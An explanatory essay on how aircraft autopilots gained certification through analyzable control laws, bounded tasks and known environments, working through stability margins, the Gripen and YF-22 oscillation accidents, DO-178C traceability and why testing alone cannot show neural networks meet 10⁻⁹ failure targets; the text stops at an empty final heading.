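# Why autopilots could be certified, and how far that precedent reaches to AI

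## Autopilot approval and the three-condition argument

An autopilot is a system that steers an aircraft without continuous commands from the pilot. Sensors measure the aircraft's pitch, bank, heading and height. A control law, which is a rule for turning flight data into commands, compares these measurements with the values the pilot has selected. It then sends commands to actuators, the electric or hydraulic devices that move the control surfaces. The sensors measure how the aircraft responds, and the cycle repeats many times a second. Engineers call this process feedback, and it lets an autopilot correct for a gust that nobody foresaw.

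Keeping the wings level is about the simplest job there is. Suppose a gust rolls the airplane ten degrees to the right. A basic control law might command:

aileron deflection = −k₁ × (bank angle) − k₂ × (roll rate)

Here k₁ and k₂ are constants, called gains, that an engineer picks for that airplane. The bank-angle term rolls the wings back toward level, more strongly the further they have tipped. The roll-rate term resists fast rolling, which keeps the wings from overshooting level. If the gains are too large or the commands arrive too late, the corrections themselves make the airplane rock. Designers therefore calculate a stability margin, which is how much the gain or delay can grow before the loop becomes unstable.

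Autopilots in light aircraft still work in roughly this way. Garmin's manual *Basic Autopilot Operation* describes an autopilot that holds the airplane's current attitude if the pilot switches it on without selecting anything else. If the pilot has already set up the flight director, a display that shows steering cues, the autopilot follows those cues instead. A button on the control yoke switches the autopilot off.

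An autopilot's authority is how much of the flight, and which actions, it may carry out without a pilot's command. This authority grew over time as autopilots went from holding an attitude, to holding a heading and an altitude, to following radio signals down an approach, and finally to landing the airplane. Regulators now treat the autopilot as one part of a "flight guidance system". *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2016), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), covers autopilots, flight directors and automatic thrust control together. Each part still does a fairly small job. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA by engineers at Honeywell and SRI International, describes conventional aircraft automation as performing specific, well-defined tasks, mostly inside a single subsystem.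 The human pilots combine those tasks into a flight.

### What certification asks for

Certification is the process in which an applicant, usually the manufacturer, shows a regulator that a design meets published requirements before it enters service. The US requirements for airliners are in part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes a counterpart, CS-25, with mostly the same section numbers. A manufacturer that wants a US certificate recognized in Europe must satisfy both, or obtain an exemption or an equivalent finding where they differ.

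The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, a circular on equipment for low visibility, makes the applicant responsible for compliance. Under the circular, a proposal for a takeoff guidance system is expected to cover the system's intended function, accuracy, reliability and fail-safe features, and how crews will use it. Such advisory circulars describe one acceptable way to show compliance, but an applicant may propose another. The legal requirement is therefore distinct from the evidence engineers have customarily offered to meet it, and the argument about AI concerns that distinction.

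Of the two sections of the rules that matter most for autopilots, section 25.1329 deals with flight guidance directly. Its older version, archived in the FAA's *Automatic pilot system* (2022), began by requiring that pilots be able to disengage the autopilot "quickly and positively", so that it could not interfere with their control of the airplane. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) replaced it with a longer rule on performance, failure protection and alerting. The current text, *Flight guidance system* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, still begins with disengagement and requires each pilot to have a quick-release control for the autopilot on the control wheel. It also requires a visible and audible warning when the autopilot disengages, a clear display of the mode it is in, and protection against straying to an unsafe speed.

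The paragraph on malfunctions is probably the most demanding for a designer. Under any flight condition appropriate to its use, the system may not put hazardous loads on the airplane or create hazardous deviations in its path. This applies both when the system works and when it fails, assuming the pilot begins to correct the problem "within a reasonable period of time". The section does not prescribe a type of control law.

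Section 25.1309, the general rule on system safety, applies to nearly everything installed on the airplane. The version now in force comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Equipment that matters for safety has to perform as intended under the airplane's operating and environmental conditions, and the worse the effect of a failure, the rarer that failure has to be. The companion guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), assigns order-of-magnitude probabilities to the rule's verbal terms. Industry standards tie each failure class to a development assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E that sets how rigorous development must be.

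| Failure class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Usual target per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
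| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | Probable | 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | None | E |

A catastrophic failure must also never result from a single fault, however unlikely that fault may be.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ is less scientific than it looks. According to the FAA, British regulators worked it out in the 1960s in connection with the Concorde program. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that airplane systems caused a tenth of them, which gave 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. They then assumed that an airplane has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each. The FAA adopted the numbers in 1982 and has kept them because service experience has been acceptable. It also warns that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not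 enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

One failure in a billion hours is one in roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight. Applicants cannot test for that long, so they calculate the overall rate from the failure rates of individual parts and the ways those failures can combine.

This works for parts that break or wear out. A mistake in a requirement or in software is different because every copy of the product has it from the first day. According to the FAA, engineers have traditionally caught such mistakes in simple systems by direct inspection and exhaustive testing. When a system performs complex functions or interacts with many others, exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can list all the states the system can be in, or impractical because there are too many tests to run. The applicant may then use development assurance, which is planned, systematic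 work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The applicant writes down all the requirements, checks that they are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them. The letters in the table indicate how much of this work a system needs.

The same two rules apply even in low-visibility landing, where the autopilot has the most authority. EASA (2022) has applicants assess failures of the flight guidance system under CS 25.1309 and CS 25.1329, and includes radio navigation facilities on the ground among the things that can fail.

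### The argument

None of this explains why applicants were able to produce the evidence. The three-condition argument offers an explanation and then draws a consequence for artificial intelligence. Written out, it has five premises:

1. Every extension of autopilot authority rested on an analyzable control law, meaning one written in mathematics from which engineers can derive its behavior over a whole range of conditions, beyond the cases they have sampled.
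2. Every extension concerned a bounded task, with a fixed start, a fixed end and measurable limits that define success.
3. Every extension took place in a known environment, whose variation engineers can describe with agreed models, such as models of wind and of radio beams.
4. These three conditions made it possible to produce the safety evidence that certification requires.
5. Learned, opaque, general-purpose AI systems lack the three conditions.

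Therefore the autopilot precedent does not transfer to such systems as it stands.

In the last premise, a learned system gets its behavior from training on data, whereas a conventional system gets it from rules an engineer wrote. A system is opaque if people cannot tell what it will do by examining its internals. General-purpose AI is a model, such as a large language model, that its developer offers for an open-ended range of tasks.

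Alves and colleagues make the closest published argument to this one. They write that safety assurance rests on "two bedrock assumptions": that engineers can predict how a system will behave in the world, and that with enough effort they can gain nearly complete insight into that behavior. They find these assumptions credible only when the system and its surroundings are both fully predictable. Traditional aircraft systems qualify because their environment consists of well-understood physics, simple devices, other computers, and trained and disciplined people. Even for these systems, the industry adds constraints. A single control law that adapted itself in flight could cover everything from a slow, warm takeoff to a fast, cold cruise, but such laws are considered too unpredictable. Manufacturers instead use as many as thirty separately certified laws, with complex rules to smooth the transitions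 between them.

The report names two obstacles for machine learning. The trained network is opaque, so there is no design or code to analyze in the usual way. There is also typically no conventional requirement to check the network against, only a set of training examples.

The match is not exact, because the two assumptions cover the control law and the environment, while the bounded task appears elsewhere in the report, where it describes existing automation. The report's concerns are about future cockpit assistants that would take over from one of the two pilots. Those would be much broader in scope than an autopilot but much narrower than a language model that anyone can ask for anything. Applying the argument to general-purpose AI is a further step that needs its own support.

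Different kinds of evidence also bear on the different premises. The claims about control laws, tasks and environments are historical and cover every extension of authority, so one approved autopilot function with a control law that nobody could analyze would be a counterexample. To assess the claim that the three conditions made the safety evidence possible, one has to trace how a derivation from a control law, a numerical limit on a landing or a wind model enters an applicant's case, and ask whether something else could have served the same purpose. That claim could be false even if the history is right, since conditions can accompany an approval without contributing to it.

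The remaining premise, which is about AI, groups together three properties that a system need not have all at once. A neural network that only steers an airplane along a runway centerline is learned, and may well be opaque, but its task is bounded. This is also the only premise whose truth could change as the technology does, for instance if researchers found ways to analyze trained networks as thoroughly as they analyze a control law.

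The strength of the conclusion depends on the role the three conditions play, and people can easily misunderstand one another on this point. On a strong reading, nobody is justified in giving a system authority over something dangerous unless it has an analyzable control law, a bounded task and a known environment. The conclusion then comes close to a prohibition, because an AI system that doesn't meet the conditions should not get that authority, whatever its test results.

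On a weak reading, the three conditions explain how engineers obtained the evidence they had for autopilots. The argument then puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to give a language model a safety-critical job. They cannot rely on the autopilot precedent alone. They have to bring another kind of evidence, and a regulator has to decide whether it is good enough.

Alves and colleagues are closer to the weak reading. They find the old constraints harder to maintain in modern systems, so they look for other foundations for assurance and propose explicit safety arguments combined with monitoring during flight. But they think autonomous systems in unpredictable surroundings are unlikely to reach the level of assurance of today's highly constrained systems, and they suggest "at least as good as a human" as a plausible goal.

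Different facts could also undermine each reading. The strong reading covers every justified delegation, so it must account for human pilots, whom authorities license on training and examination even though nobody has a control law for them. The weak reading makes no claim about people, but it would fail if the approval of autopilots had rested mainly on something other than the three conditions. Possible alternatives that the argument leaves aside are limits on how far an autopilot can move the controls, redundant channels, and the pilot's ability to override it. Alves and colleagues think the safety case for today's autopilots depends largely on a human taking control when the automation makes an error or disengages.

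## What makes a control law analyzable

Of the three conditions, the analyzable control law has the most mathematics behind it. A law is analyzable if an engineer can use equations for the airplane and the controller to prove that a property holds for a class of inputs, such as every gust up to a certain strength. The property might be that the bank angle never strays more than five degrees from the selected value, or that every disturbance eventually dies away.

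A flight test supports a weaker claim than the derivation does. If the autopilot copes with forty gusts, the test shows that the property holds for those forty, but whether it holds for the forty-first is a matter of judgment. The derivation covers the forty-first too, provided that the gust belongs to the class and that the equations describe the airplane, though the second condition causes most of the trouble.

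Linearity makes the derivations manageable. In a linear system, doubling the input doubles the response, and the response to two gusts together is the sum of the responses to each. An engineer who knows what a one-degree disturbance does therefore knows what a ten-degree disturbance does. Any gust is a sum of sine waves, so an engineer who knows the response to sine waves of every frequency can work out the response to any gust. No real airplane is exactly linear, but most come close for small departures from steady flight.

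### Transfer functions and stability margins

Engineers describe each part of a feedback loop by its transfer function, the ratio of its output to its input, written in terms of a variable s. Multiplying by s means taking a rate of change, and dividing by s means adding up over time. Bank angle is roll rate added up over time, so the transfer function from roll rate to bank angle is 1/s.

Setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1, shows what a part does to a sine wave of frequency ω (in radians per second). The result is a complex number. Its size is the factor by which the part scales the wave, and its angle is how far the part shifts the wave. A negative angle means a lag.

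Transfer functions in a chain multiply. Their product once around the feedback loop is the open-loop transfer function, L(s). With the loop closed, the airplane follows the selected bank angle according to

actual bank ÷ selected bank = L(s) / (1 + L(s))

The loop is dangerous if L = −1 at some frequency, because the denominator is then zero. A wave of that frequency goes around the loop and returns at its original size but upside down. The controller subtracts the measured angle from the selected one, which flips the wave again, so the wave sustains itself and the airplane would keep rocking even without a gust.

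Stability margins measure how far the loop is from that point. For the gain margin, one finds the frequency ω₁₈₀ at which the lag around the loop is exactly 180 degrees and asks how much the gain could grow before the wave returned at full size:

gain margin = 1 / |L(jω₁₈₀)|

Engineers usually state it in decibels (dB), 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so that 6 dB is a factor of about two. For the phase margin, one finds the frequency ω_c at which the wave already returns at full size and asks how much more lag it would take to reach 180 degrees:

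phase margin = 180° + angle of L(jω_c)

Dividing the phase margin, in radians, by the gain crossover frequency ω_c gives the extra delay, in seconds, that would bring the loop to the edge of instability. That figure is useful because computers, sensors and actuators all add delay.

### A bank-angle hold, worked through

Take an autopilot that holds the wings level and whose open loop is

L(s) = K / [s(s + 1)(0.1s + 1)]

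The factor 1/s turns roll rate into bank angle. The factor 1/(s + 1) describes the airplane's roll response. After a step of aileron, the roll rate reaches about 63 percent of its final value in one second. The factor 1/(0.1s + 1) describes an actuator that responds ten times faster. K combines the autopilot's gain with the power of the ailerons. To keep the algebra short, this law uses only the bank angle and leaves out the roll-rate term, so all the damping comes from the air's resistance to rolling.

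The edge of stability is where 1 + L(s) = 0 for some s = jω. Multiplying out gives

0.1s³ + 1.1s² + s + K = 0

and putting s = jω gives

(K − 1.1ω²) + j(ω − 0.1ω³) = 0

Both brackets must be zero. The second gives ω² = 10, so the airplane would rock at about 3.16 radians per second, or once every two seconds. The first then gives K = 11. Every disturbance dies away if K is below 11, and the rocking grows if K is above it.

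The size of L at that frequency is K/11, so the gain margin is 11/K. At K = 1 this is a factor of 11, or 20.8 dB. The phase margin is measured where |L(jω)| = 1, which is at ω = 0.784 when K = 1. The integrator contributes 90 degrees of lag there, the airplane's roll response 38.1 degrees and the actuator 4.5 degrees. The total is 132.6 degrees, about 47 degrees short of 180, so the phase margin is about 47 degrees. The same steps for other gains give the following figures, where overshoot is how far the airplane swings past a newly selected bank angle.

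| K | Gain margin | Phase margin | Extra delay the loop can tolerate | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8 dB | 47° | 1.05 s | 21% |
| 2 | 14.8 dB | 32° | 0.45 s | 40% |
| 5.5 | 6.0 dB | 12° | 0.09 s | 73% |
| 11 | 0 dB | 0° | none | rocks indefinitely |

A common rule requires at least 6 dB of gain margin and 45 degrees of phase margin. The loop meets both requirements at K = 1. At K = 2 it still has ample gain margin, but its phase margin is too small. Under the gain requirement alone, K could rise to about 5.5, where a 20-degree change of bank would overshoot by almost 15 degrees. The phase requirement keeps K below about 1.1.

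Engineers can also use the equations to check performance. Under American military requirements, an attitude-hold mode must return the bank angle to within one degree of its reference after a five-degree disturbance in smooth air. The time limit is three seconds for fighters and five seconds for other airplanes. The loop needs about 3.8 seconds at K = 1 and 3.2 seconds at K = 2, so both gains are fast enough for a transport but too slow for a fighter.

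Flight testing could measure the overshoot and the settling time. The margins would be much harder to test because they concern airplanes nobody has built, such as one with ailerons ten times as powerful or one with a computer that responds a second late. A test program also can't cover every gust. The derivation at K = 1 covers all gusts and all those altered airplanes, as long as the rest of the model holds. In practice, engineers use flight tests largely to check the model. They put small sine waves into the controls, measure the response and compare it with the calculated L(jω).

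### Where the usual margins come from

Control engineers usually trace the 6 dB and 45-degree figures to MIL-F-9490D, a US Air Force specification of June 1975 for the flight control systems of piloted aircraft. The Air Force Flight Dynamics Laboratory (AFFDL) published a companion volume, *Background Information and User Guide for MIL-F-9490D* (1975), to help users interpret the requirements, and later summarized two studies that set out to validate them (AFFDL, 1977).

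The Department of Defense issued the specification's last edition, *Flight Control Systems* (MIL-DTL-9490E), in 2008 and declared it inactive for new design the same day. That edition refers designers to AS94900, a standard from the engineering society SAE.

The margins, a factor of two in gain and an eighth of a cycle in phase, allow for errors in the model, such as an aileron slightly stronger than modeled, a slower actuator or a wing that bends. No theorem sets these values. The right size depends on how wrong the model might be, which engineers have to judge from experience. A margin therefore rests partly on the same kind of evidence as a flight test, although it lets engineers conclude much more from that evidence.

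### Gain scheduling

The worked loop describes an airplane at one speed and one altitude. The force on an aileron grows with the square of the airspeed, so at twice the speed a degree of aileron rolls the airplane about four times as hard. If the autopilot's gain stayed fixed, K would rise from 1 to 4. With the other numbers in the model unchanged, the gain margin would drop to 8.8 dB and the phase margin to 18 degrees. At about 3.3 times the original speed, the loop would reach K = 11 and start to oscillate.

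Designers deal with this by gain scheduling. They choose a grid of speeds and altitudes, often with several weights and flap settings. At each grid point they calculate the steady flight condition, derive a linear model for small departures from it, pick gains and check the margins. In flight, the computer reads the airspeed and altitude and interpolates between the stored gains. For the bank-angle hold, the schedule would mainly make the gain inversely proportional to the square of the airspeed, which keeps K near 1.

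Nobody designs interpolated gains directly, so engineers also have to check margins between the grid points. Each check assumes that the airplane stays at that flight condition. This assumption causes little error if speed or altitude changes slowly compared with the control loop's dynamics. In a violent maneuver it may fail, and the margins at the separate points then guarantee nothing about what happens as the airplane moves between them. The thirty or so separate laws that Alves and colleagues describe are an elaborate response to this problem.

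A schedule also differs from an adaptive controller, which computes new gains in flight. An engineer can print the whole schedule and examine every entry before takeoff.

### When the actuator cannot keep up

A linear model puts no limit on how fast a control surface can move. If the control law commands an aileron to move at 200 degrees per second, the aileron in the model does so. A real actuator has a maximum speed (its rate limit) and a maximum travel. At either limit, the control surface stops following its command, which is called saturation.

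Rate limits are particularly awkward because they add delay. Suppose the command is a sine wave of amplitude A and frequency ω, so that its fastest movement is Aω, while the actuator can manage only R. Once the command asks for roughly twice the limit or more, the surface spends all its time moving at full speed in one direction or the other, and its position traces a triangle wave. It turns around only when the command crosses its current position on the way back. The surface travels from center to peak in a quarter of a cycle, so its peak is πR/(2ω), and the lag φ follows from

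cos φ = πR / (2Aω)

If the command requires three times the rate limit, the surface reaches only about half the commanded deflection and lags by 58 degrees, which is more than the loop's entire phase margin at K = 1. The smaller deflection also reduces the gain, which offsets some of the lag's effect on stability in a loop like this one, so the lag alone does not prove that the loop goes unstable.

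At K = 2, the loop goes unstable if the disturbance is large enough. Suppose one degree of aileron eventually produces one degree per second of roll, and the actuator is limited to 10 degrees per second but has no limit on its travel. Released from a 10-degree bank with the ailerons centered, the airplane returns to level in a few shrinking swings. Released from 30 degrees, it rolls through level to about 33 degrees on the other side, then back to about 42, and the swings keep growing. In the linear model, both disturbances die away, and the gain margin of 14.8 dB and phase margin of 32 degrees are the same in both cases.

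The linear result is still correct for small disturbances. But the margins can't be used to determine how small the disturbances must be, because the equations used to calculate them leave out the rate limit.

### The Gripen and YF-22 accidents

Two fighter programs ran into this problem around 1990. The airframe of Sweden's Saab JAS 39 Gripen is unstable, and a small deviation grows faster than a human can notice and correct it. A computer keeps the airplane steady by continually moving the control surfaces, and it takes the pilot's stick movements as requests. The pilot and the stabilizing function therefore share the control surfaces and the limits on how fast those surfaces can move.

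The first Gripen prototype flew on 9 December 1988. According to Aeroseum's *The Gripen*, a museum's account of the project, test pilot Lars Rådeström was coming in to land from the sixth flight on 2 February 1989 when the airplane began to swing violently from side to side and crashed. The control system had already been a concern. A parliamentary commission thought the government should have told parliament more clearly about the problem in the years before the crash, according to FV-nytt's summary of its findings, *JAS-kommissionens rapport om Gripen-projektet* (1994).

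The second Gripen accident happened in front of a crowd at the Stockholm Water Festival on 8 August 1993, with the same pilot flying. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by the Swedish accident investigation board, Statens haverikommission, reconstructs the accident from the flight recorders. The pilot was flying a slow left turn at about 300 km/h. His angle of attack, the angle between the airplane's long axis and the oncoming air, averaged 21.7 degrees, above the display limit of 20. Above that limit an automatic trim function switched off, as designed, and he had to hold the stick about two degrees to the right to keep a constant bank.

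To level the wings, the pilot moved the stick right by about as much as in rehearsal. Because the stick was already two degrees to the right, it briefly reached its stop, and the airplane rolled about 25 percent more sharply than in rehearsal and went past level. He corrected to the left and pushed the nose down, and the control surfaces reached their maximum rate of movement. From then on the airplane responded later and later to the stick, and each correction made the next swing worse. About two and a half seconds after he began to level the wings, the airplane was out of control. He ejected unhurt, and the airplane crashed on the island of Långholmen. About fifteen people reported injuries, most of them fairly minor.

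Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation, although the name seems to blame the pilot. According to Statens haverikommission, the human becomes merely a machine element in the control loop and cannot stop the oscillation by an effort of will. About the only thing that helps is letting go of the stick. The Gripen had a warning light for control surfaces moving at full rate, but its designers had delayed all warnings by about a second to suppress false alarms, and it came on after control was already lost. A military evaluation that spring had found the warning a nuisance and recommended lowering its level or removing it.

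The investigators found no broken part that contributed to the accident. Apart from a failed map display, the airplane worked as designed, and its documents showed it was airworthy. The fault was in the design, which let a pilot command more movement than the control surfaces could deliver.

Saab had known part of this. While preparing that version of the software, its engineers found that the airplane could be forced beyond its angle-of-attack limits and out of control. They judged the margin sufficient because they did not expect a pilot to make the stick movements that would cause this. Statens haverikommission considered that judgment reasonable but thought Saab should have studied the problem more deeply, given the known effects of rate limiting.

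Saab had already used a simulator to study rate limiting during landing. Pilots had to work extremely hard to keep control once the four wing surfaces spent an average of more than about 2 percent of the time moving at their maximum rate. Nobody had examined the problem as thoroughly for the other speeds and maneuvers cleared for flight.

Pilots also behaved differently in the simulator. Its picture of the outside world was simple, its cockpit did not move, and nobody's life was at stake. On Saab's measure of stick activity, one test pilot scored 24 when landing the real airplane and 7 when landing the simulator in similar turbulence. The second pilot scored 14 and 10, and the third scored 11 and 2. Because pilots made gentler inputs in the simulator, it was poorly suited to revealing a problem that only large and rapid inputs can cause.

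The airplane over Stockholm, the first production Gripen, also differed somewhat from the one that engineers had validated. It weighed considerably less than the prototypes, needed less stick force and allowed the stick to travel further in roll. Statens haverikommission could not say how much each difference contributed, but believed that together they played a part. Saab had no clear limit on how far an airplane could differ from the validated configuration before engineers had to repeat the validation.

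The YF-22, the prototype of the F-22 fighter, crashed in 1992 after a similar oscillation. Its pilot was climbing away from a low pass over the runway at Edwards Air Force Base in California when the nose began to pitch up and down, with the tail surfaces at their rate limits. The airplane struck the runway and slid to a stop, and the pilot survived.

None of these accidents involved an autopilot or an airplane approved to carry passengers, so they don't contradict the historical premise about autopilots. They show how a control law written in mathematics can still have a dangerous property that the analysis misses. The part missing from the analysis was mostly the pilot, whose behavior no equation describes in every situation.

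An autopilot's commands come from known equations, and a designer can limit how far and how fast it moves the control surfaces. These limits protect the airplane after a failure, and they also help keep it in the range where the linear calculation is accurate. Because the analysis is valid partly due to the limits, it is harder to treat the two as competing explanations for why regulators could approve autopilots.

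### Criteria for rate limiting

Engineers now sort pilot-induced oscillations by the mathematics needed to describe them. In Category I, the airplane and pilot behave almost linearly, and ordinary margins calculated with a simple pilot model give reasonable guidance. In Category II, a rate or position limit is reached while everything else stays roughly linear. Category III covers more complicated behavior, such as a control law that changes in the middle of a maneuver. Categories II and III can begin very abruptly, and a pilot may feel no deterioration until the airplane stops responding properly, which is how the Swedish investigators described the Gripen.

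For Category II, Holger Duda at the German aerospace center DLR developed the open-loop onset point criterion in the 1990s. The engineer assumes the pilot moves the stick as far as it will go and calculates the lowest frequency at which this drives an actuator to its rate limit. The engineer then looks up the loop's gain and lag at that frequency. If the gain is high and the lag is already near 180 degrees, the additional lag from the saturated actuator is likely to set off an oscillation. If the gain is low, the actuator can saturate without much effect.

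The criterion restores some of the analyzability lost to rate limits, because an engineer can apply it at every point of a gain schedule before anyone flies the aircraft. It is weaker than the calculation that gave K = 11, though, because it treats the pilot as a simple amplifier, approximates the triangle wave by a single sine wave, and uses a boundary between safe and unsafe that researchers set partly from simulator experiments.

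### Guarantees about a model

An analyzable control law provides a guarantee about a model, within the range where the model is accurate. For the bank-angle hold at K = 2, disturbances die away if they are small enough to keep the actuator below its rate limit and if the airplane's true gain and delay lie inside the margins. A derivation cannot establish either condition, so engineers need actuator measurements for the first and flight data for the second.

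Such a guarantee is still valuable because its assumptions are explicit and checkable. When the analysis fails, investigators can usually find out which assumption was false. After the Stockholm crash, simulations showed that a pilot could lose control of the Gripen at angles of attack well below 20 degrees, a danger that the equations already implied but nobody had checked for.

Whether people can ask all the right questions about a control law depends on how complicated it is. Engineers wrote every Gripen control law, and in principle anyone with the documents could have analyzed it. But Statens haverikommission found the laws so complex that reviewers had difficulty fully understanding how they worked, and judged that a single person could no longer grasp how the whole airplane worked. Only a few people at Saab had the expertise to develop such laws. So even control laws written by hand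 vary in how analyzable they are. A wing leveler with two gains is much easier to analyze than a fighter whose laws change with speed, load and angle of attack.

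## Determinism, traceability and the limits of testing

"Deterministic", "traceable", "analyzable" and "explainable" describe different properties, and a system can have almost any combination of them, but people who argue about neural networks in aircraft often use the words almost interchangeably. A system is deterministic if the same input and internal state always produce the same output. It is traceable if documents link each requirement to the design and code that implement it, and the code back to the requirements. It is analyzable if engineers can derive its behavior over a range of conditions, and explainable if a person can follow why it produced a particular output.

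| System | Deterministic | Traceable | Analyzable | Explainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing leveler with two gains and full documents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same wing leveler without its documents | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same wing leveler, documented, with a random jitter in its commands | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program with 300 documented mode-switching rules | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
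| Computer-optimized linear controller with 40 internal variables | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frozen neural network | Yes | No | Barely | Rarely |

The jitter makes each flight slightly different, but an engineer can calculate how far the bank angle will wander. Every rule in the 300-rule program matches a requirement, and after an incident an engineer can see which rules applied. But 300 on-off conditions can combine in about 10⁹⁰ ways, so nobody can check them all. With the optimized controller, an engineer can calculate the stability margins but can't tell a pilot in plain terms why the elevator moved two degrees and not three.

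### The case for frozen networks

A neural network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers to compute its output. Training automatically adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. A network is called frozen if its weights do not change once it is in service.

Engineers who want to put such networks in aircraft often point out that they are deterministic. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Kyle Ford of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, who told an industry panel that a frozen model gives the "Same input, same output every time." In *How Daedalean plans to certify its AI-based autopilot* (Head, 2019), Luuk van Dijk, founder of the Swiss company Daedalean, called it a misconception that AI is necessarily non-deterministic.

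A frozen network can be deterministic, in which case engineers can replay a failure exactly and every copy in the fleet responds alike. This answers a common complaint, which Alves and colleagues include as "nondeterministic behavior" among the difficulties with future autonomous systems.

In service, though, the exact same input rarely recurs. Even a tiny camera picture of 100 by 100 gray dots, each in one of 256 shades, can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸² forms. Engineers can test almost none of them, so they need a reason to think that good behavior on the tested pictures extends to the others. Determinism doesn't provide that reason for a neural network, as linearity does for a simple control law.

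Determinism does not remove chance either, as Butler and Finelli (1993) explain for ordinary programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Such a program always gives the same answer to the same input, but its surroundings determine which inputs arrive and when, so failures occur at random times.

Neither company relies on determinism alone. Van Dijk said that Daedalean had tools for examining what happens inside its networks, which would be a step toward analysis. Ford argued that engineers should verify a feature by its behavior and its effect on safety, however they implement it. Ford's approach is reasonable if tests can reveal enough about the behavior, which depends on how rare failures have to be.

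### What DO-178C requires

Ordinary software has a version of the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that digital systems can respond discontinuously, so a correct answer for one input doesn't guarantee a correct answer for a similar input. Aviation deals with this largely through traceability.

The main standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in December 2011. Developers begin with what the aircraft system needs from its software. From this they write high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do, and then low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from. They record the links between each level and the next, down to the code, so that a reviewer can check that every requirement has code and every piece of code traces back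 to a requirement.

Developers then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise, which is called structural coverage. Suppose the software must sound a warning if the airplane is below 500 feet and its landing gear is up. The amount of coverage depends on the development assurance level:

- At level C, the tests must execute every statement, and one test that sets off the warning can do that here.
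- At level B, they must also make every decision come out both ways, so there has to be a test with no warning.
- At level A, they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes three tests here: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up.

If no requirement-based test reaches some piece of code, either a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. A forgotten branch that closes the throttles at 10,000 feet would show up this way.

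A neural network's code can pass all of this easily. Each unit in a common type of network computes

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are inputs and the w's and b are numbers set by training. A programmer can write a requirement for this formula, implement it in a few lines and cover every branch with a handful of tests. If someone replaced the weights of a runway detector with those of a network that recognizes cats, the same code would still pass the same tests.

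Aviation already uses stored tables of numbers, such as gain schedules, but a margin calculation justifies each gain. Nobody can say which requirement a given neural network weight implements, or what would be wrong with the airplane if that weight were 5 percent larger.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) reaches the same conclusion. In traditional engineering, a designer derives lower-level requirements from higher-level ones and explains how the lower-level set covers the higher. A designer can't do this for a learned network, because the lowest-level requirement is the trained network itself. Conventional methods can still show that hardware and software correctly carry out the network's arithmetic, but they can't link that arithmetic to the aircraft's requirements.

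Developers can move some of the documentation to the training data. On Ford's panel, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation said developers must prove their data represent the full range of weather, lighting and geometry the aircraft will meet. That would link the requirements to the data, but it would not show that training turned the data into the right weights, so much of the evidence would still have to come from tests.

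The FAA suggests extensive stress testing as one possible remedy. Stress testing works well for a wing, because a wing that survives 150 percent of its expected load will probably survive 100 percent. Littlewood and Strigini object that software usually has no comparable scale of stress. They see stress testing of software as a way to find bugs at best.

### How long a test would have to run

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and the tests faithfully reproduce service conditions. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is

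P(no failure) = e^(−λt)

An applicant wants to show with 99 percent confidence that λ is no more than 10⁻⁹. The test must then be long enough that a system with a rate of 10⁻⁹ would get through it without a failure only one time in a hundred. A worse system would get through even less often. So

e^(−10⁻⁹ × t) = 0.01

t = ln(100) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁹ hours

That is 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years on one test rig. One failure during the test would raise that to about 6.6 billion hours. The same formula gives the following times for the usual targets.

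| Failure class | Target per hour | Failure-free hours needed | On one rig | On 100 rigs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 6 months | 2 days |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 53 years | 6 months |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 5,300 years | 53 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years | 5,250 years |

Butler and Finelli instead ask how long one would wait, on average, for the first failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the average wait is 10 billion hours. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and they thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

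The argument is much weaker in the upper half of the table. If a network performs a function whose failure could be no worse than major, a hundred rigs could produce the evidence in half a year without anyone understanding the weights. Ford's view that behavior is what matters is therefore plausible for these functions. Collins's first machine-learning project with the FAA has a similarly modest function, calculating the best cruise altitude.

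### Attempts to shorten the test

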